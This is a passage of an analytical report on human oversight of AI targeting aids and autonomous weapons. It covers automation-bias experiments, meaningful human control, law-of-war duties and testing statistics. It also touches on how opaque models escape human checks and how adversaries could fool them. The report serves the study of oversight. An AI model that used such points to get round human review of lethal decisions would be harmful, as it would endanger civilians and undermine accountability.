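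The 2018 review describes two experiments with RoboLeader, a program that advised people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. When the program recommended a change of route, it gave no reason, a short reason such as "Dense fog ahead", or the same reason with the age of the report, such as "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

In the first experiment, people knew little about the alternative route. The short reason made them less complacent and improved their choices without adding to their workload. When the age of the report was added, people performed about as badly as they had with no reason, while reporting more trust. The researchers thought the age was ambiguous, because fog reported an hour ago might since have cleared or thickened.

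The age of intelligence is sometimes vital, as the outdated database entry for the school in Minab shows. Designers should therefore include it and make clear what the operator should do about it. A message such as "Report is an hour old: check before rerouting" might have worked better, though the experiment did not test this.

In the second experiment, people had information about both routes, and the reasons helped much less. The reasons seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency, while others were less affected. The same screen may therefore suit some crew members better than others.

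The review also covers a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. When the screen included the robot's expected outcomes, people trusted it more and were better at understanding its reasoning and predicting its next state. Showing its uncertainty as well brought no further benefit. These results concern understanding and trust, and provide little evidence about whether people would have overruled the robot at the right moments.

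### Automation bias in identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. It shows how people treat advice when they have to decide quickly, though the experiment did not use explanations. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

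After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, after the participant answered, an AI or a human analyst recommended an answer, and the participant could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

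People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With other factors held constant, those with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

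The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears. Many participants also had good reason to take advice, since someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses little by following a machine. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Those who got every practice round right switched their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

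### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

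| | Public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Trials in which people switched to a wrong AI answer | 143 | 20 |
| The same, as a share of those trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most useful because it includes only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice accuracy. The 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap: 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets.

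Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Another likely reason is that the cadets were much better at the task. Adjusting for practice accuracy only partly accounts for this, since five rounds give a rough measure of skill. The three years between the surveys also matter, because ChatGPT appeared during them and many people learned that a confident AI can be wrong. A control group of civilian students in 2025 would have helped separate these explanations.

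The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, though the two groups scored almost the same on a scale of trust in AI (0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public). Stated trust would not have predicted this difference.

The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description made little difference to the public. Both advisers were equally accurate in this experiment, although paying attention to testing is sensible in real life. A one-sentence description nearly doubled how often future officers changed their minds, which is a reason to check what suppliers write about their products.

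The paper's figures on the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, are harder to accept. It reports that cadets did this in 229 of the 516 trials, and the public about equally often. But the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. From these figures, the paper concludes that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice had not made them readier to take good advice.

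A more likely explanation is that the count includes cadets whose first answer already matched the AI's, so they had nothing to change. The paper says it used only trials in which the AI contradicted the person. But 516 is almost exactly the expected total of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed. Relative positive AI reliance, which leaves out cases of agreement, would have given a clearer answer.

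*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes a more extreme experiment, in which people in two simulations identified enemies and civilian allies, then received random feedback from an AI. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent in both. They were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian ally than of an enemy, so bad advice may be more likely to make people hold back than attack. Holding back is safer for civilians, but it can endanger soldiers who fail to recognise a real attacker.

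### What makes explanations help or harm

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI in a meta-analysis. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Another meta-analysis, by Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022), also found no significant benefit from adding explanations to AI advice.

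Individual experiments suggest that the average effect is near zero because explanations help in some conditions and harm in others, rather than because they do nothing.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when they made a difficult answer easier to check. This fits the results with unmanned vehicles, where people could compare the program's reasons with their own messages. It suggests that an analyst will benefit more from a link to the original photograph than from a paragraph about why the label is plausible.

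**Time and difficulty.** In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These rounds hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear. But an explanation that operators have no time to check does little except encourage them to agree.

**Expertise.** Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI improved performance when the people were better at the task than the AI, and reduced it when the AI was better. A skilled analyst is more likely to know which recommendations to reject. Armies often buy AI for tasks that people do too slowly or badly by themselves, so its users may lack this advantage.

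Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reports that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People who use a machine that is nearly always right get little practice in catching its mistakes. Showing them errors in training could help, but it could also make them trust the machine too little. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* notes that, in forecasting tasks, people lose trust in an algorithm very quickly after it errs, and more slowly in a person who makes the same mistakes.

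Trainees also need to be told which outputs were wrong, because practising with a faulty system may otherwise teach them to make the same errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found in three experiments that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

### From volunteers to crews under fire

No published experiment appears to have given military officers a language model's plan containing known errors and counted how many they found. The nearest evidence comes from doctors reading AI-written explanations, students choosing between vehicle plans and cadets identifying aircraft. Each resembles part of an officer's task, but a campaign plan has many possible faults and no set of correct answers to check it against.

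Trained crews may do better than volunteers because they know their equipment, can ask colleagues for help, and have more reason to care about the result. The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course for completing the survey, and nobody was at risk if they chose wrongly.

Other differences, however, suggest that overreliance could be worse in the field than in the experiments. The AI was wrong in about half of the aircraft trials and in three of eight vehicle missions. A system that an army has accepted into service will probably be wrong much less often, so its users will be less prepared for an error. Volunteers also worked for minutes or hours, while a crew may see the same program give good advice for months. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to trust its system, so training can increase overreliance as well as reduce it.

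Crews are also often tired. In a simulated search for undersea threats, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that using software to point out possible targets did not improve detection when people were alert. Fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator who is more confident in a mistake has less reason to read an explanation, even a good one.

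The aircraft experiments also tested only how people respond to a recommendation on the screen, so they could not measure errors of omission, in which an operator overlooks a threat because the machine gave no warning. Explanations attached to alerts cannot prevent these errors, because no alert appears.

In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) warns that screens meant to explain AI add complexity, which can compromise human control. The RoboLeader trial supports this warning, since two extra words cancelled the benefit of a good explanation. The size of such effects in combat is unknown, but there is little reason to expect people who misread an ambiguous message in a quiet laboratory to read it correctly under fire.

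## How opacity weakens human control over the use of force

Experiments measure how often people accept wrong advice but do not settle how much control a person ought to have over an attack. Since 2013, campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have mostly discussed that question using the term "meaningful human control". They disagree about what the person in control must understand, and so about how much opacity matters.

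### What the person in control must understand

The term comes from a British campaign group named after Article 36 of a 1977 treaty on the law of war. The group's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to the British government's promise that weapons would always be under human control. The group replied that a human sets some limits on any weapon's mission, and that setting some limits is not enough.

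It asked for control over each attack. The operator and the planners should know the target area, the likely effects of the weapon and "why any specific object has been suggested as a target". A person should start the attack by a deliberate action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for it. Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

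A requirement that an officer know why an object is a target can mean that she must know why the software labeled it as one, or that she must have evidence that it is a lawful target. If a large image model labels the object "rocket launcher", she cannot meet the first requirement, but she can meet the second with a clear photograph taken that morning, however opaque the model is.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's 2015 primer on meaningful human control requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be properly tested and its operators properly trained. Horowitz and Scharre ruled out an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", but they did not require an explanation of any individual output.

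In a 2016 paper, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who had coined the term "meaningful human control" at Article 36, called for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user; a chance to intervene in time; and accountability. An opaque model fails the transparency requirement almost by definition, unless good documentation of its behavior counts as transparency.

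These lists of requirements had little theory behind them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need outside but cannot make himself leave the house lacks this control, because his phobia does not respond to the reason to help, even though he recognises it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the account from one person's mind to a group of people and machines, and derived two conditions.

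**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If children are at the target, the system should detect them and the attack should change accordingly. The system should also respond this way in situations that have not yet arisen. One image classifier, for example, told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It was tracking the wrong property and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

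**Tracing** requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designed or used it and who has a proper moral understanding of it. This person must be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold her responsible for those effects.

Tracing therefore directly requires human understanding, while a system could satisfy tracking by responding to the right facts without anyone knowing how. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably", so somebody needs evidence that it does. A readable rule can be checked by reading it, but to discover that the wolf classifier relies on snow, somebody has to think of testing it on a husky in the snow.

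Tracing is easier to satisfy than it may sound, because the person who understands the system need not be its operator. It can still fail when the necessary knowledge is split between people. An engineer may know that a model confuses bulldozers with tanks, and an officer may know that there is a building site in the area. If they never speak, nobody understands what the weapon is likely to do there.

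### Choosing a system and setting its limits

Opacity first weakens human control when a commander decides whether to use a system. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot should check before takeoff that his aircraft will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check and the aircraft later prevents him from avoiding a collision, he is responsible because he skipped it. He also has to rely on mechanics, inspectors and engineers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

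The user of an opaque model can check little except its test record. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results are enough. A system may have reached right answers for wrong reasons, as the wolf classifier did, and the same reasons may later produce a disastrous answer.

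After choosing a system, the commander sets limits on its use. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, imagines a weapon that finds tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers have stopped work but enemy tanks are still deployed.

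She can set that limit only because she knows about the bulldozers. If the weapon used a large image model with a weakness that no tester had found, she would not know which places or hours to avoid.

Limits on a weapon's range and explosive power let a commander cap the damage an opaque weapon might do, even if she can't predict its mistakes. Wood points out that a weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, and that a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Whether the cap is low enough depends on who is within range.

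Wood also suggests requiring several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks. If a camera and a microphone each mistook one bulldozer in ten for a tank, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only one in a hundred. But a bulldozer is loud and heavy, so a microphone and a vibration sensor would tend to make the same mistake. An engineer can see this shared weakness if the sensors follow readable rules, but if they use opaque models, she has to test them together to find it.

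### Judging a single output

A person who approves each target is supposed to catch the errors that testing and limits did not prevent. How many she catches depends on what she knows. In the following invented example, a program nominates 1,000 targets, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, and four reviewers handle the same list.

- One approves everything.
- One rejects 10 per cent of the list at random.
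- One checks only that the target is a man. All the right targets are men, and five of the wrong ones are women.
- One has recent photographs and reports. She catches 30 of the wrong nominations but also rejects 5 per cent of the right ones.

| Reviewer | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Total approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
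| Rejects at random | 810 | 90 | 900 | 10% |
| Checks only for men | 900 | 95 | 995 | 9.5% |
| Has recent photographs and reports | 855 | 70 | 925 | 7.6% |

The list that the random reviewer approves is as inaccurate as the one she received, even though she looks conscientious for turning down 100 nominations. She prevents ten mistaken attacks only by shortening the list, and that benefit disappears if her superiors ask for another 100 nominations to replace those she rejected.

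The general rule is simple. Let e be the share of nominations that are wrong, and let a and b be the shares of wrong and right nominations that the reviewer approves. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

e × a / [e × a + (1 − e) × b]

This is lower than e only if a is smaller than b, that is, if she approves wrong nominations less often than right ones. To do that, she needs information that correlates with the machine's errors, which time, seniority and the power to refuse do not provide by themselves.

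Checking that a target is a man resembles the check that an officer told +972 he made on each of Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds. It catches one kind of error, a woman holding the phone, but not the more worrying kind, a man who looks like a militant in the data but is not one.

A second reviewer helps only if she knows something the first does not. If she independently catches 30 per cent of the remaining errors, and again rejects 5 per cent of the right targets, the share of wrong targets falls from 7.6 to about 5.7 per cent. If she sees the same screen and reasons the same way, she will approve what her colleague approved. At Minab, a reviewer who checked the nomination against the targeting database would have found that they matched, because both contained the same long-standing mistake.

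A reviewer can catch some errors without an explanation of the software. A recent photograph of the school's playground would have revealed the error at Minab, which even a perfect account of how Maven ranked the site might not have done. Opacity does the most damage when the reviewer has no other information, as when a program infers from thousands of phone records that a man belongs to an armed group.

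Even the best-informed reviewer in the table approves 70 wrong targets and rejects 45 right ones. To make fewer mistakes than that, an army has to improve the nominations as well as the review.

### Intervening in time

A person who supervises a weapon can stop it only if she notices soon enough that something is wrong. For example, if a weapon displays its chosen target 12 seconds before it fires, and the operator needs four seconds to find the target on her screen and two to send the order to stop, she has six seconds left for judgement. If the weapon displays five targets at once, she has two seconds for each after allowing time to send the order, which is less than the four she needs to find one.

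People can supervise a system at high speed when they have a definite sign to look for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe collision-avoidance systems in aircraft. Pilots defer to these systems in split-second emergencies but may override them in certain cases. One such case, which pilots can learn about before they fly, is when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously ignoring his own system.

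The supervisor of an opaque weapon often has no sign that something has gone wrong. Boothby distinguishes a system that malfunctions, perhaps because an enemy has hacked it, from one that works as designed and still gets the task wrong. He wants testers to establish whether the system reliably warns its operator of a malfunction. In the second case the system would give no warning, because its software would have detected nothing unusual.

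Armies also have a motive to discourage users from questioning a system's output. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal study of opaque weapons, Kwik and van Engers note that speed is the benefit armies most often expect from automation, and that users who second-guess the output slow the process to human speed. Those doubts might stop a mistaken attack, so an army that discourages them to gain speed gives up some protection against mistakes.

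### The legal duties of an attacker

The law of war imposes duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, but it does not mention explanations. These duties come mainly from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Much of this law also binds states that have not joined the treaty, because it has become customary.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited. Kwik and van Engers cite the M-87 Orkan, a rocket launcher that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated as indiscriminate when used against Zagreb, because its users could not direct it at particular targets there. Any artillery officer could have explained why the rockets scattered. A weapon can therefore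 be perfectly comprehensible and still unlawful to use in a given place, because its lawfulness under this principle depends on where the rockets will land.

This also suggests that an opaque weapon can be lawful if its users have good reason to expect it to hit legitimate targets. The law has never required perfect accuracy. A well-tested model that finds warships on the open sea could meet the duty even if nobody can explain how it recognises them.

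The harder case is a single doubtful person or building. If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, the treaty requires them to treat that person as one. Wood infers that armies acting in good faith will set their software cautiously and accept more missed targets in return for fewer mistaken ones. If +972's sources are right, Lavender's users did the reverse when they ran short of targets. A confidence score of 0.90 seems to measure doubt, but the treaty gives no figure to compare it with. A good test record shows how often the program is right in general, but not whether the building an officer has to judge is one of the unusual cases.

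Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Applying this rule requires predictions, such as how many people are in a targeted building, and a judgement about whether the harm would be too great.

Software can help with the predictions, and US forces already used programs to estimate blast damage in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Engineers can test such estimates against real explosions. But a single figure can hide how the risk is distributed. Suppose a program reports four expected civilian deaths. This could mean that four people almost certainly live in the target building. It could also mean a 95 per cent chance of one death and a 5 per cent chance of 61, because the building may be a shelter (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 61 = 4). A commander might reasonably accept the risk in one case and send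 someone to look at the building in the other. If the program cannot show her which case she is in, she cannot make the comparison the law requires.

A program that judges whether the harm is excessive raises a deeper problem, because there are no agreed right answers to train or test it on. Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar, argued in a 2023 article that programs that recommend whether an attack is proportionate are unfit for the purpose because they do not use anything like legal reasoning. Woodcock also worried that programs that supply only the estimates could shape the commander's judgement.

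A commander may not be able to fully explain this judgement either. Article 36 says that there is no way to explain where the tipping point lies and that legal scholars disagree about it. But others can question a commander about her reasons, as investigators did after the *Vincennes* shootdown, and the law assigns the judgement to her. If she adopts a program's verdict without knowing which factors it was based on, it is doubtful that she has made the judgement herself.

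**Precaution** requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. What is feasible depends on the situation. A crew under missile attack may have only the system's output, but a staff preparing a target list weeks before a war can look up recent photographs and would struggle to justify relying on an unexplained ranking instead.

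### Can an attacker rely on an output that nobody can explain?

Kwik and van Engers focus mostly on foresight. An attacker's legal duties refer to the harm she "expects" and the advantage she "anticipates", and the law excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. They think it unrealistic to expect a commander to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake. She needs to know beforehand how the weapon will react to the conditions she is sending it into, including crowds, clutter and an enemy trying to deceive it. They suggest that understanding how inputs affect outputs would probably be enough, and they want developers to provide that understanding before the weapon enters service.

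They also conclude that using a fully opaque system could violate the law, because its users could not foresee what it would do. This argument does not cover a thoroughly tested model, which is not fully opaque because its developers know a good deal about how its inputs affect its outputs, even if they cannot follow what happens in between. Their study also deals mainly with weapons and leaves out purely digital decision aids, so applying the argument to programs that rank targets extends it beyond what they studied.

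Boothby asks whether an unexplained output from a decision aid "taints" the decision of a human who relies on it, and is inclined to think it does not. A commander may assume that the equipment her state has issued is lawful to use within its stated limits. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a higher threshold where a mistake would be worse, up to ten out of ten for a decision such as whether to use a nuclear weapon.

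That is a reasonable account of what a commander may assume about the equipment, but it does not cover the target. An officer using a lawful ranking program still has to verify what it ranks first, just as a soldier with a lawful rifle still has to decide whom to shoot. If she has other evidence, the program's opacity hardly matters. If the output is her only evidence, she is relying on an error rate, and whether that satisfies the law depends on how low the rate is in conditions like hers, how she knows it, and what else she had time to check.

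Boothby leaves open whether several linked AI systems could create a "field of un-explainability" that makes the combined system unacceptable. Linked systems could be worse than one opaque model. In the invented depot example, for instance, the final summary left out the earlier programs' confidence scores.

### Answering for the result

After an unlawful attack, a state has to find out what went wrong, prevent a repetition and, for serious violations, prosecute those responsible. Opacity makes all of this harder. If investigators cannot tell why a model labelled a bus as an armoured vehicle, they may not be able to correct the fault, and every other weapon that uses the model may have the same fault. A munition that destroys itself on impact also destroys any records it carried.

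Criminal guilt usually depends on what a person knew. As Kwik and van Engers explain, the International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused knew a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Some legal systems require only that she was aware of a risk and reconciled herself to it. Even that standard is not met if she had no idea what the system might do.

An American case from finance illustrates how opacity can make intent harder to prove. A court upheld the conviction of a trader, Michael Coscia, whose program had placed false orders to manipulate the market. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program that would do this. If he had asked only for the highest profit, and the program had learned by itself that false orders were profitable, his intent would have been much harder to prove. Similarly, it is easier to convict an officer who ordered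 an attack on a school than one who used a program that had learned to rank schools highly as targets.

Opacity also makes it harder to establish who caused harm. If wind blows a missile off course, courts still regard the person who fired it as the cause, provided that a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. But if an enemy disguises a lorry to fool an opaque system, the disguise may lead the system to attack a civilian, which neither side foresaw. It may be impossible to show afterwards that the disguise caused the attack.

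The less a user knows about a system, the harder it is to blame her, which creates a perverse incentive not to learn about it. An officer who approves 925 nominations and knows from tests that about 7.6 per cent are wrong can be practically certain that some of the attacks she approves are unlawful, even though she believes each one is probably lawful. It is unclear how a court would treat that knowledge.

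In a reply to the philosopher Isaac Taylor, Wood (2024) doubts that there is much of a responsibility gap, because in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows. Wood is right about moral responsibility for the decision to deploy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point with a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is to blame for drinking before driving. An officer who uses a system without knowing its weaknesses can be at fault in the same way.

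To convict someone of deliberately attacking civilians, a court needs proof of more than a careless decision to deploy the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming a person who lacked the relevant knowledge and opportunity would be unfair and difficult to enforce. The state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. This may help victims obtain compensation, but it does not identify anyone who should have acted differently.

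Responsibility within an army covers more than criminal guilt. According to an article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Australian doctrine expects commanders to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public. The article raises the concern that a commander who cannot account for an AI system's conclusion will fall short of that standard. She might still justify her decision by describing the checks she made, but only if she made some. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes a remedy that starts earlier, in which commanders learn how autonomous weapons behave in exercises, trials and operations, then give the weapons their instructions in "advance control directives".

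### Does control require an explanation?

In a 2026 article, Wood makes the fullest recent case that opacity does not weaken human control over the use of force. He distinguishes the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, from the "policy loop", in which people set them. In his view, only the policy loop matters for control. A person who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of the room even though the thermostat has no information about her reasons. If she forgets that a sick colleague who needs warmth is coming, she has used her control poorly but has not lost it.

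Wood uses this example to argue against the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail this condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adapt to all the morally important features of their surroundings. Wood replies that no law requires a weapon to respond to reasons, and that rifles do not respond to reasons either.

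He also calls the demand for control over individual attacks a disguised ban. Such a demand would rule out missile defences that nobody objects to and that must react faster than any human can. Taken literally, it might even rule out a shell that scatters fragments, since no gunner knows where each fragment will land.

Parts of this criticism are mistaken. The tracking condition applies to the operators and their screens as well as the machine, so the whole arrangement can respond to reasons that the weapon itself cannot. For example, a commander can respond to such reasons by keeping Wood's anti-tank weapon away from a building site. Article 36 openly wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, so it was hardly disguising its aim. But it also recognised in its paper that one attack may include several target objects. It said supporters of existing ship defences justify them by the operator's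 understanding of the sensors and her control over where and for how long the systems operate, which is close to Wood's own position. The group complained that Britain had not said how much understanding or control was enough.

A more serious difficulty comes from Wood's own condition that the user must know a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. Wood accepts that deploying a weapon is not enough for control, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. In his example, a soldier sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, and the weapon extends the soldier's will. If the soldier knows that it may mistake a bulldozer for a tank and sends it anyway, he has accepted that risk, and the outcome is still his.

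Someone using a weapon with an opaque image model may not know what risk they are accepting. They want to destroy armoured vehicles, but the weapon will attack whatever its model labels as an armoured vehicle, and nobody can list in advance how the two differ. Wood replies that this unpredictability is a possible failure of distinction, not a loss of control, much as a soldier controls a grenade but not its fragments. The comparison is only partly apt. The soldier knows roughly how far the fragments fly and can keep civilians out of range, but nobody can limit the harm from an unknown flaw in a model this way, at least until testers have found it.

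Wood is probably right that a person can control a weapon without watching each attack or reading an explanation of it, but to do so the person must know when the weapon goes wrong.

Others question putting so much weight on humans. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, has argued that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an unrealistically rational human soldier. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he answers three of those critics and doubts that he and they will ever agree. His argument is a useful reminder that a person in control may also make the wrong decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since they regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. Diplomats now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", though the Lieber Institute's *Human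 Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that states remain sharply divided over it.

Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" when it carries out what a person has already decided. A decision aid, he argues, is often "will-offloading", because the machine makes a recommendation first and the person then tends to defer to it. Someone who approves every recommendation is in the loop but, on this view, has no control. An autonomous weapon may therefore leave its user with more control than a program that only gives advice.

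This reverses the usual ranking, in which a human in the loop is the safest arrangement, and it fits the figures for the reviewer who rejects at random. But the distinction depends more on how people use a machine than on what kind of machine it is, as Wood partly concedes when he says design and training can make a difference. An analyst who forms her own view of a building before consulting the machine's ranking still makes the decision herself, while a Harpy operator who loads a target list she has never examined has handed over part of hers.

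## Testing, limits on use and record-keeping

Even when nobody can tell from a model's weights where it will fail, an army can test the model, restrict where and when people use it, teach operators how it tends to behave, and record what it does. All four measures have gaps, most of them wider for an opaque system than for a Harpy.

### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The article does not prescribe a method or require states to publish their findings, so outsiders rarely learn how much evidence the reviewers had.

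Lawyers dispute whether this duty extends to a program that only ranks targets. The article also covers any new "means or method of warfare", and a ranking program arguably changes an army's method of attack. But a state that reads those words narrowly could review a missile thoroughly without reviewing the software that suggested its target.

A comprehensible weapon is much easier to review. The Harpy's engineers know the boundaries of its rule, so they can test signals on either side of them. With the illustrative tolerance of 20 megahertz around 3,000 megahertz, the munition should accept a signal at 3,019 megahertz and ignore one at 3,021. A few such tests, together with the written rule, cover many cases. A large image model has no boundary that anyone can write down, so its reviewers must rely on a sample of test cases.

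### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

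p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper 95 per cent bound on a system's failure rate is about 1 per cent, because a system that fails once in 100 uses would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing all 300. Testers would need 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent. A single failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6 per cent.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but a careful commander cannot assume so. If a program produced 1,000 recommendations an hour, as a US admiral said Maven could, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean ten bad recommendations an hour.

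The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Testers learn little more from 300 frames of one video of one lorry than from a single frame. In the next example, a vehicle-recognition model passes 300 independent trials, but the testers ran most of them in the desert.

| Conditions | Clean trials | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 200 | 1.5% |
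| Forest | 90 | 3.3% |
| Snow | 10 | 26% |
| City | 0 | No bound |

The overall figure of 1 per cent applies only if the army meets desert, forest and snow in the same proportions as the testers did. In a winter campaign, the test record would be compatible with a failure in every fourth case. (The table uses the exact formula, because 3/n becomes inaccurate when n is small.)

In war, the enemy also partly determines the conditions. If a launcher crew discovers that a tarpaulin fools the model, the crew will use tarpaulins as often as it can, however rare they were in testing. Testers can ask colleagues to play the enemy, but this will reveal only the tricks those colleagues think of.

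Test results also depend on what the testers count. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that a system may reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without taking account of nearby civilians. Another system that holds back when the target is unclear would hit fewer vehicles and so look worse in a test that counted only hits. Testers therefore need to include cases where the right decision is not to attack.

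*Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), would have states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Engineers can say what changing one tolerance in a Harpy will do, but after retraining an image model they cannot tell from the new weights whether the impact is significant. They would have to repeat many of the tests to find out whether a review is required.

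### Limits on area, time and targets

Limits on use can make up for some of these weaknesses. If testers have good results only from the desert, a commander can keep the weapon in the desert. Limits can also cap the number of mistakes, as well as the damage from each one, and people can work out that number without understanding the model. If a weapon wrongly attacks 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it encounters, it will make about five such attacks in an area with 500 of them, but probably none in an area with 20. A weapon that carries two missiles can make at most two mistaken attacks before somebody reloads it.

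The draft by the GGE on LAWS calls for limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. It also calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct or self-disabling mechanism. The Harpy already has several of these features, since its planners set a target list, a search area and a place where it destroys itself.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends a stricter limit on targets, under which states would use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their purpose, use or location. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A weapon launched while the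 soldiers were aboard might reach the bus after they had left, whereas a tank would still be a military object when the weapon arrived.

A Harpy with only military radars on its list would meet this condition. But the limit would not protect the school beside the radar, because it applies to the target and not its surroundings.

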